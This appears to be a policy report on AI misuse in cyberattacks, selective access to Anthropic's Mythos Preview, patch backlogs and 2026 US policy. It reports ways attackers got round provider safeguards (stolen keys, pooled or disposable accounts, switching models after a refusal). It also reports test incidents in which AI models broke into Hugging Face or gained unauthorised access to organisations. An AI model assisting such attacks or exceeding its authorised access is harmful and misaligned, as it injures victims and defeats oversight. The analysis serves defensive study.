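| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Hosted Claude | Targeted about 50 organisations and found unknown flaws in a security product | Anthropic's investigators |
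| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group | Hosted Claude, partly through stolen keys | Took data on about 200 customers of one software company | Anthropic's investigators |
| Lone French-speaking activist | Hosted Claude through stolen keys | Took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform | Anthropic's investigators |
| Four groups working in different languages | Mostly Claude, with some open-weight DeepSeek | One compromised at least 15 organisations | CrowdStrike examined servers they had left open |
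| Operator whose notes were in Russian | Several frontier and local models | Turned new patches into working attacks with no human involved | Google found an exposed server |
| Criminals planning a mass attack | Unknown, but probably not Gemini | Built an exploit for a zero-day, which they may never have used | Google analysed the exploit |
| Intruder at an internet provider | Unknown | Reached subscriber records and compromised three servers in 13 minutes | Microsoft's investigation |

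Microsoft linked the last intrusion to CyberStrikeAI, a tool that directs a separate AI model, so the name doesn't show whether that model was hosted.

The newer cases show that small groups can work at a scale that once took many skilled people. In one attack by ShinyHunters affiliates, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login data from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. ITPro describes another criminal who planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

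It is less clear how often AI runs a whole attack. CyberInsider reports that Google had not seen an attacker use AI this way by September. But Aspen Digital, a policy group, describes a ransomware attack in July that the security company Sysdig reported as the first an AI agent had run from start to finish. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 attacks since 2023 in which someone reported or credibly suspected the use of AI, but it rates only 25 of them as run by the AI on its own.

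### The limits attackers escape

Aиcriminal who has stolen a hospital's records won't be deterred from entering them into a hosted model by the provider's practice of keeping prompts for 30 days. Criminals also don't need anyone to approve a budget, and sometimes they don't need a budget at all. ShinyHunters affiliates used a key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks, at that victim's expense.

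Attackers can also tolerate failure. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) examines AI chat logs and related files that attackers accidentally exposed online. One French-speaking operator had a list of 9,180 computers and took data from 54 targets, or one in 170. Many of the others were probably never vulnerable, but the operator lost little by trying them. A hospital couldn't accept a patch that worked on only one machine in 170, and it would also have to make sure the patch didn't crash the others.

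Some attackers are more careful with live systems than others. A gang that wants data quickly may not mind crashing a server, but a spy who hopes to read a ministry's email for a year does, because a crash would prompt an investigation.

### The limits that remain

Bans by AI providers are the most visible limit on attackers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* notes that the total was higher, because Anthropic included only accounts it had enough detail to study.

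A ban does little to stop an attacker who has another account ready. Google found one China-linked group pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and another trying to register new ones automatically. An attacker with a stolen key doesn't need an account of their own, although the key stops working once its owner notices the theft and replaces it.

Checks on who may use the strongest models seem to have worked better. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. In all the hacking cases Anthropic described in September, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking on Fable or Mythos, but it found one case of illicit distillation, which is training another model on a stronger model's answers.

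This evidence is encouraging but weak, because Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects and Fable was generally available for only about two months of the period.

Attackers who want to avoid providers need hardware, and a successful gang can afford it. The group that wanted the pre-release model had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. At the rates in the previous section, $1.5 million would rent enough chips to run GLM-5.3 for fourteen years.

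Models sometimes fail at the tasks attackers give them, as they do for other users. In the logs that Biasini studied, one operator had a model try about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. Another operator's agent spent a long time on an exploit that seemed to crash its target but never gave control of it. According to Markovic, Google reports a large number of AI-written exploits that don't work. These waste defenders' time too, because someone has to check each one.

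Finally, attackers risk being caught. Google found that the automated attack tools now in use are faster but less stealthy, and leave traces that make them easier to detect. Some attackers are already trying to avoid detection. The group linked to Russian intelligence used agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it. Anthropic still discovered the group through its use of Claude, so the stored conversations that worry a bank's lawyers can also expose attackers.

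### How restrictions affect states, criminals and amateurs

States have the most alternatives. According to CSIS, most assessments suggest that China either has models with cyber abilities like those of the newest American ones or will have them in just under a year. But money and engineers don't guarantee a working system. Google watched one China-linked espionage group try to build its own agent, and the group never got beyond attempts.

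Oddly, a group linked to Russian intelligence relied on an American company's hosted model. Perhaps it had no alternative as good, or perhaps it thought the risk of discovery was small. The provider had a chance to watch the group and cut it off, which would not have been possible with a self-hosted model.

Organised criminals can afford hardware, but many prefer to steal access. The group that attacked thirty AI companies evidently valued a pre-release model more than the open-weight models it could have downloaded. Controls on the strongest models therefore probably delay criminals, at least until an open-weight model meets their needs.

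Restrictions should matter most to amateurs, who may have neither the money for hardware nor the skill to set it up. Amateurs who buy access from resellers can also be cheated. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. Some of those customers may have wanted a discount rather than a way around restrictions.

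Free attack tools weaken this barrier. ARTEX began as a tool for authorised security tests, but the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, health care, energy and other sectors. GitHub no longer hosts its code, but researchers later counted 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 90% of which had first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). This count doesn't measure attacks, and some panels may belong to researchers or legitimate testers. Still, the removal came too late to stop the tool from spreading.

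Investigators disagree about how much AI helps people with little skill. Biasini found that novices could make malicious tools but struggled to improve them, while experts built far more capable ones. Anthropic concluded from 832 accounts it had banned that technical skill no longer separates low-risk attackers from high-risk ones. It sees the difference in their orchestration, meaning how well they set up AI to carry out the stages of an attack.

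The two findings can be reconciled because orchestration is also a skill. The lone activist in Anthropic's report built custom tools and directed several agents, which most amateurs couldn't do. A free tool that handles the orchestration would help novices more than a better chatbot would, which makes the spread of ARTEX more worrying.

### Why self-hosted models rarely appear in the record

An AI provider can see misuse of the models it hosts. If an attacker runs a model on a rented machine, no AI provider has the prompts, and the victim sees only the attack. Investigators may guess from the code that AI helped write it, but they often can't tell which model the attacker used. *AI Hacking Incidents* names a model in only 119 of its 289 cases.

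A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose that 100 attackers use hosted models and 100 run their own. If investigators identify the model in 30 of the hosted cases but only three of the others, then 91% of the published cases will involve hosted models, although the true share is half. In general:

published ratio = true ratio × ratio of the chances of discovery

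Published cases can't show whether attackers use hosted or self-hosted models more, because nobody knows how much more likely misuse of one kind is to be discovered than misuse of the other. If hosted misuse were ten times as likely to be discovered, a record with four hosted cases for every self-hosted one would mean that self-hosted attacks were 2.5 times as common as hosted ones.

Each provider sees only part of what attackers do with hosted models. Attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), so one company may see only the stages that look harmless. Providers' case studies also don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic calls its September cases notable rather than typical, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company gave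 no figures for the overall scale.

Attackers' own servers and computers are a better source, because they can show any model the attacker used. CrowdStrike found mostly Claude and some DeepSeek on the servers of the four groups it studied. The exposed server Google reported on connected to hosted and local models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers in Biasini's study used mostly closed models, but this result was likely from the start because he had looked for logs from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

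This evidence has its own bias, since it covers only people careless enough to leave their files open. It suggests that careless attackers like to use hosted models when they can get them. A competent intelligence service might choose differently, and it would be much less likely to leave a server open where CrowdStrike could read the files.

Some attackers may not know which kind of model they are using. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that a criminal service sold as an independent model actually ran on commercial ones. Its customers may have thought they were beyond the providers' reach.

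### Did banned state groups move to their own models?

Cisco Talos claims that state-sponsored attackers "simply moved" to self-hosted models after providers banned them. It names no group and describes no case.

Some evidence suggests that attackers have not moved entirely to models of their own. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes bans in 2025 on accounts whose activity overlapped with known China-linked groups, but Google still found China-linked groups seeking hosted models in 2026. They pooled accounts or tried to create disposable ones, which they would not need to do if they used only their own models. The group linked to Russian intelligence was also still using Claude during the period that Anthropic's September report covers.

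The closest evidence of attackers moving to self-hosted models is malware that Google described in November 2025, but it doesn't show such a move. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* reports that malware from attackers including Russian and North Korean state groups used models such as Gemini and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder. Google hosts Gemini, and an open-weight model can also run on a hosting company's computers.

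Biasini documented one attacker who switched to an uncensored model after another model refused to help. The attacker, who spoke Spanish, went on to copy a database with more than 1,300 users. But nothing links this attacker to a state, and the switch was prompted by a refusal, not a ban.

Talos may still be right about some groups, since a successful move would leave little trace. But the word "simply" is harder to defend, because state-linked attackers in the public record have gone to some trouble to keep their access to hosted models.

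### How far attackers' access exceeds defenders'

Attackers don't appear to have better models than defenders. Selected organisations have had Mythos Preview since April, while the documented attackers used older Claude models and DeepSeek. Most companies could use those models too, even if they rejected the retention rule.

Attackers faced the fewest limits in AI companies' own tests. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals before the models broke into Hugging Face. Aspen Digital reports that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. These incidents show what a model can do without safeguards, but they are weak evidence of what criminals can get.

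Attackers' main advantage is that they can use a model immediately and for any task it doesn't refuse. If it does refuse, they can switch to another the same day without asking who will store the data, while a careful company may need a legal review, a security assessment and a new contract before switching. Hospitals and small firms are at the greatest disadvantage if they reject the terms of hosted models and can't run one themselves. A large company with verified access and its own security team is the least disadvantaged, and may even have an advantage over attackers.

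Much of attackers' speed has little to do with access to AI. Aspen Digital cites figures that put the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation at under a day, while organisations take a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. The first figure excludes the many flaws that nobody ever exploits. Most of the 43 days would remain even if AI providers dropped every restriction.

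Aspen Digital points out that defenders have legitimate access to their systems, more computing power and far more people than attackers, though these advantages help only when defenders use them. Defenders also benefit while the strongest models remain hard for criminals to get. That benefit will shrink as open-weight models improve, and Aspen Digital expects attackers to choose those models over ones that American companies monitor closely.

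## What happened when some defenders got a stronger model first

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access to a model that neither criminals nor most other defenders could use. This programme, Project Glasswing, is the closest thing so far to an experiment on selective access. The largest companies in it then published many more flaws than before, without taking longer to fix them. It is less clear that the programme made attacks harder, and most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects still have no known patch.

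### Who got Mythos Preview, and when

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners: itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The partners could use Claude Mythos Preview to defend their own and open-source software, and many had already been doing so for several weeks. More than 40 other unnamed organisations also got access, and IBM joined in May. Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London describes these arrangements in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the main study of the programme. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so price was hardly a barrier for the partners.

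Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Some also used the model for other work, and at one bank it helped detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they included companies in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Each had to meet security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted that Anthropic declined to name them.

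That brought the total to about 200 organisations. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. A small water utility was unlikely to get a place, but it could benefit if the company that makes its control software got one.

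### How the study separates access from everything else

Mosk compares the partners with firms that couldn't get the model. Counting only the partners' flaws before and after April would not be enough, because AI tools were improving for everyone. The data come mainly from the CVE list, a public register that gives each disclosed flaw an identifier.

The group with access consists of the twelve launch partners and IBM. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small makers of routers. Since September 2025, Anthropic had barred any company with majority Chinese ownership from all its models, so none of these firms could join at the launch or in June. The comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026 and uses this equation:

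log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always having more flaws than a router maker, and the month effect accounts for anything that changes for all firms at once. β is the extra growth in N at firms with access. It measures the effect of the model only if flaw counts in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate.

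That assumption would fail if China had tightened its disclosure rules in April. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and it bars researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. Stricter rules would have made Chinese firms look worse for reasons unrelated to AI.

Mosk found no signs that Chinese companies were holding flaws back. After the launch, they published 62 flaws a month in their own products, up from 46. If they had been holding flaws back, a larger share would have come out through independent bodies that don't need the company's consent, but the share stayed at just over 60%. More independent researchers got credit for flaws in Chinese products than before. As a further check, Mosk treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier, and the effect disappeared. Public data could not reveal flaws that the authorities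 kept out of every database.

Anthropic bars Russian firms too, but they add little. Only nine appear in the data, with ten flaws between them during the comparison period.

A second comparison uses 26 large firms outside China that weren't partners at launch, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several banks. Some may have joined in June, so this comparison ends in May and covers only two months of access.

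### How much more the partners published

Compared with the Chinese firms, disclosures rose by roughly 120% (β = 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.2), or about 36 more flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of flaws that could do serious damage rose about two and a half times. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those of flaws that show up as a crash.

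The partners do not seem to have been releasing old reports they had held back. That should have lengthened the time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it, but the median fell from 75 days to 22. The flaws credited to a firm's own staff also rose from about four a month to 32, which is the most direct sign that the model was finding new flaws.

The average hides large differences between firms. The table gives the number of flaws per month for some of them.

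| Firm | Access to Mythos Preview | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From launch | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | From launch | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | From launch | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | From launch | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Not at launch | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Adobe | Not at launch | 64 | 53 | 144 |
| Huawei | Barred | 19 | 16 | 12 |
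| Tenda, a router maker | Barred | 42 | 49 | 30 |

Google's total rose more than ninefold, while the Linux Foundation's barely changed. The 120% figure counts each firm's growth equally. Under a method that gives more weight to firms with many flaws, the increase is about threefold.

Oracle's jump complicates the study's findings because Oracle wasn't a launch partner. It may have joined in June or used other tools. Relative to the 26 large firms outside China, the partners' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for that figure is weaker.

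Some of the growth may also come from an earlier model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public in February, and Chinese firms couldn't use it either. When Mosk allows for a separate change in February, the increase due to Mythos Preview falls from 120% to about 63%. The lower estimate may be too low, since the partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

The 40% figure is probably more relevant to a bank deciding whether to accept a new model's terms, because a bank that declines can still use older Claude and GPT models, as the large firms in the second comparison could. The Chinese firms had to rely on weaker domestic models. But the 40% figure covers only two months, and the partners' lead over the Chinese firms grew during the year.

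### Whether the extra flaws slowed down repairs

Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative to measure how quickly companies fix flaws. The programme passes researchers' findings to software makers and publishes them once a fix is out. The partners took no longer to fix the reported flaws than before, and the data make a slowdown of more than about 13% unlikely. Linux distributions, which package other people's software for users, still took a median of one day to ship a fix for a flaw in the partners' products.

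These records cover only flaws that have been fixed and published, so they wouldn't show a backlog of unfixed ones. Thirteen firms each published 36 extra flaws a month, or about 470 in total. At that pace, it would take 21 months to publish the 10,000 serious flaws that partners found in the first few weeks. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 10,000 come from about 50 organisations and flaws in a company's internal systems may never get a public entry. Still, the gap is large enough that Mosk thinks repair may be the bottleneck for undisclosed flaws.

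### Outside researchers moved to other firms' code

Large software companies pay outside researchers who report flaws to them. These researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, and in April they began competing with partner companies that did. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month, so they hadn't given up.

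This helps companies without access, because skilled people started looking at their software instead. But the numbers are small. Among the 981 researchers who had mainly studied the partners' code, the drop was about one flaw per researcher every two years, or about 490 a year in total. The partners were publishing almost that many extra flaws every month. Part of the decline may have begun in 2025, before the launch.

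Outside reports about the partners' products roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credits in 2024. Some of these newcomers may have been using public AI models, but the study doesn't establish this.

### Whether attackers lost ground

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of flaws attackers exploited did not detectably change.

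Suppose the partners publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, which is 1.4%. If the partners then publish 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share is:

14 / 2,500 = 0.56%

The share has fallen by 0.84 points, nearly as much as in the study, although attackers have lost nothing. Using the 2.2-fold rise the study found for all flaws, the share would be 0.64% and the fall 0.76 points. The 95% confidence interval for the measured fall is from almost nothing to about 1.8 points, so the larger number of published flaws could explain the entire fall. Mosk also attributes the fall to dilution.

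The zero-day results look more promising at first. The study counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers were already using it on the day it became public. The share of the partners' flaws that were zero-days fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms. One would expect such a drop if the model had let the partners fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have used.

But one would also expect a lower share of zero-days if the model had no effect on attackers. Many zero-days become public because someone catches an attack in progress. Flaws that a company finds by scanning its own code usually enter the register before anyone has used them, so adding thousands of them lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically.

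Mosk found no clear change in the number of zero-days, which is the better test. The partners have only about four zero-days a month, and the comparison, this time with the large firms outside China, includes only two months of access. The estimate is a 29% fall, with a 95% confidence interval from a 73% fall to an 84% rise, so a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. A benefit might also take longer to appear, because attackers had probably already developed, before the launch, most of the zero-days they used that summer.

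According to the study's summary, AI helped defenders fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. That is true, but nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would ever have found, so the claim that attackers lost ground remains unproven.

There is somewhat better evidence against the opposite fear, that publishing so many flaws would help attackers. The number of partners' flaws with published, working exploit code rose by about two thirds, and a standard scoring system rated the new flaws as no less likely to be attacked than the old ones. Yet recorded attacks didn't rise in proportion. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding targets. The data rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners' products, but not a moderate increase.

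Attackers also had little time to respond, and they did not have Mythos Preview. With a comparable model, they might work through a longer list of published flaws.

### Defenders outside the study

The study measures how selective release affected some of the world's largest technology companies. It is much weaker evidence about companies that turn down a model because of its data terms, because all 13 firms accepted access and none of the comparison firms is known to have refused it. A firm that declined would probably differ from both groups, such as by having stricter lawyers or fewer engineers.

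We learn little even from JPMorganChase, the one bank among the 13. It had no published flaws during the study, because banks don't usually announce mistakes in their private software. If Mythos Preview helped it fix hundreds, the register wouldn't show it.

The register also contains only flaws that someone has found and disclosed. Nobody can count the flaws that remain in the code, so a rise in disclosures can't show how close the partners are to finding them all. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, whether more searching by both sides eventually favours defenders depends on how close they are to finding every flaw. The study also doesn't measure whether users installed the fixes.

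### Where flaws wait for repair

The queue is easier to see in open-source software, because Anthropic publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities its models find there. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
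| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws tripled. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

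In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most reports were still within the usual 90 days, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. By November, the first reason no longer applied to the reports from May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, about 60% would still have had no known patch. The other two reasons remain plausible. Some reports may also be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 without an independent check, sometimes at maintainers' request.

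The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the early figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. The company now publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it didn't alter the record. The fingerprints don't let anyone judge the flaws before the details are published.

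A second backlog forms before the reports go out. By November, the models had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 6,009 to be genuine but had reported only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic says that it and the firms lacked the capacity to report many others.

Pesoli and colleagues predicted this kind of pile-up. Their cost model, which earlier gave the price of confirming a flaw, also covers the work of fixing it. Dividing their total by the number of genuine flaws gives:

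cost per accepted fix = (C_G + C_V) / N + h_r w_r + h_t w_t

C_G is the cost of generating the reports, C_V is the cost of checking them, and N is the number that prove genuine. The second term is the hours spent preparing a patch and its tests, multiplied by hourly pay. The third is the same calculation for the maintainer who reviews and releases the patch. A more accurate model increases N, which reduces the first term, but it doesn't change the other two unless it also helps with the repair.

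In an early test on Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, and Mozilla accepted 22 as security flaws. Suppose the reports cost $10,000 to generate, each report takes an hour to check at $150 an hour, and each genuine flaw takes ten hours to patch and review at the same rate. Finding a genuine flaw would then cost about $1,218, and fixing it would cost $1,500. If all 112 reports had been genuine, finding each flaw would have cost only about $239, but fixing each one would still have cost $1,500, and the total repair work would have grown from 220 hours to 1,120.

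Accuracy has improved a great deal. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, compared with 20% in the Firefox test. The comparison overstates the improvement, because the firms count duplicates and flaws that a maintainer won't bother to fix.

Checking the model's bug reports still takes work at some companies. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that Cloudflare's team considered the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. However, Cloudflare's own account, summarised in Security MEA's *Cloudflare Highlights Emerging Risks and Realities of Frontier AI Models*, describes a bias towards over-reporting and a heavy burden for reviewers, especially with code in C and C++. Both accounts can be true if the model makes fewer mistakes per report than human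 testers but writes far more reports.

Companies repair flaws much faster when they own the code. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's scanning product, customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day in the open-source projects. The customers could change their own software without waiting for a volunteer. Lack of access to a good model may well be what holds such companies back, but a model that is better at finding flaws mostly adds to the backlog of a volunteer who already has 50 unanswered reports.

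Users then have to install the patch. Organisations take a median of 43 days to fix a known exploited flaw, up from 32, according to Aspen Digital. Verizon's study of breaches found the same 11-day rise in data ending in October 2025. If the two figures come from the same source, the delay was growing well before Mythos Preview existed. Linux distributions, by comparison, typically need one day to prepare a fix.

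### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October, security researchers using OpenAI's and Google's models in audits found two severe flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, The Next Web reported. An attacker could use the flaws to run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's code is public, so the researchers didn't need anyone's private data, and data-retention terms couldn't have stopped them.

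The defenders had found the flaws and were preparing a fix, but news of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports from the time, including one from Amazon, whose decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October. The PHP team released its fix on 21 October at 14:00 UTC. According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), another security company's decoys first received suspicious requests about 16 hours before the release. It isn't clear whether the earliest attackers learned of the flaws from the leak or found them independently.

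In Commey's model, the defender-first window closed before anyone outside the PHP team could deploy protection. Site owners then had few choices. Some took their sites offline, and others turned off certain kinds of file upload as a stopgap, although a PHP developer warned that only the update would really help. The flaws affected versions back to PHP 5.4, but the team's new releases covered only version 8.2 and later, with separate fixes for a few older ones. Anyone still running PHP 7.3 had to move to a newer version first, which can break an old website.

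*PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the morning of 26 October, one laboratory's decoys had received more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, and that the busiest hour so far had been that morning.

Few of the attempts seem to have worked. A researcher at Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on his own decoys, which he had set up to be easy targets. Nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in at a real organisation by 26 October. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim two days later. SC Media UK reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had built an exploit that worked on ordinary servers and was keeping it private, so the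 lack of mass attacks didn't mean they were impossible.

By December, people in the field were asking whether they had overreacted, a question that *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) discusses. It is hard to answer because fast patching and a flaw that was difficult to exploit would both have led to few successful attacks. If fast patching made the difference, a small online shop was protected because its hosting company installed the update overnight, and the owner didn't need an AI model.

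## Policies that could speed up defenders

In 2026, governments and AI companies worked mainly on giving more defenders access to better models. They did less to help defenders fix the flaws those models found, although unpatched flaws were already accumulating in open-source projects. The most helpful policy depends on the defender, because a large bank, a hospital and a volunteer project each run into a different barrier first.

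### What the US government ordered

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would make security tools easier to get, including the most capable models where appropriate. It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those who should benefit.

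The order provided no new money. It directed the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could go to applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection", so any grants would pay for finding more flaws rather than fixing them.

Aspen Digital credits CISA with one useful result, a directive that helps federal agencies decide which flaws to fix first. Agencies consider whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit, and how much damage an attack would do. A hospital could use the same method for free. But weeks after the deadline, Aspen Digital was still suggesting ways for CISA to get models to small operators. It also criticised the government for putting restrictions ahead of help.

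On 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum that told national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. If a vendor disables a system an agency relies on, the agency's remedy under the memorandum is to end the contract, which may deter vendors but doesn't restore the system. The memorandum doesn't help hospitals or banks, which lost access to Fable 5 a week later because of the government's export order.

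### Gold Eagle

The June order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The administration announced it on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, under the name Gold Eagle. Researchers and companies can report flaws through an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University. Software removes duplicates and ranks the reports, and the university's analysts then decide which to take up with the makers of the affected software. Participation is voluntary.

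A month after the launch, it was still unclear how much Gold Eagle would help, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, said that checking reports, merging duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. She doubted that the university had enough analysts, and without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months.

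Dan Lorenc, the head of the software security company Chainguard, thinks the worry about false reports is a bit outdated. Anthropic reports that outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, which supports his view. Gold Eagle might therefore do more good by telling hospitals which patches are urgent and what to do when they can't install one. Lorenc thinks this is an important job for government, which also knows more than most companies about which industries foreign states and criminals are targeting.

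Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, argued instead for restaffing CISA, noting that Congress had already given it the job. CISA has since lost more expertise. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, reported in October that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving. Industry has set up its own projects, including one at Lorenc's company, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, also describes state schemes. Someone who finds a flaw may now have to work out which of several bodies to tell, and in what order.

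A central list of unpatched flaws would also attract attackers. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack a thousand projects if they could find all the flaws in one place. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that an intruder got into part of the systems of the Treasury's financial crimes unit in late November. Nothing connects that breach to Gold Eagle, whose reports arrive through the university. But it won't reassure companies deciding whether to share their flaws, and Gold Eagle's success depends on industry's trust, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

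Even a well-run clearinghouse needs competent people to receive its reports and act on them. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that most private organisations and the government still lack basic processes for handling a reported flaw.

Moussouris urged officials to record a baseline at the start, because without one nobody would know whether Gold Eagle had helped. The median times from report to patch and from patch to installation would show whether defenders had become faster, but the number of reports received would be a poor measure.

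### British guidance and American bank rules

On 22 June, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, told company boards to act within months rather than years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also published questions that organisations should ask before using a model to look for flaws, according to Aspen Digital. The UK AI Security Institute described using frontier models to confirm configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems at fairly low cost. This is encouraging, but the institute employs AI specialists, which organisations such as town councils don't have.

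Guidance can't keep a British hospital from losing access to a model under another American export order. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a frontier developer negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, and pool resources with their neighbours. A guarantee would require few resources from the country that obtained it. But the country that produced the model might break the guarantee if it believed the model was dangerous, so hospitals would still need a fallback.

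American bank regulators have dealt with AI more directly. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in ordinary business. The framework ties controls to the consequences of failure rather than to how advanced a model is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a model that reports flaws to an engineer should need lighter controls than an agent that changes a payment system by itself.

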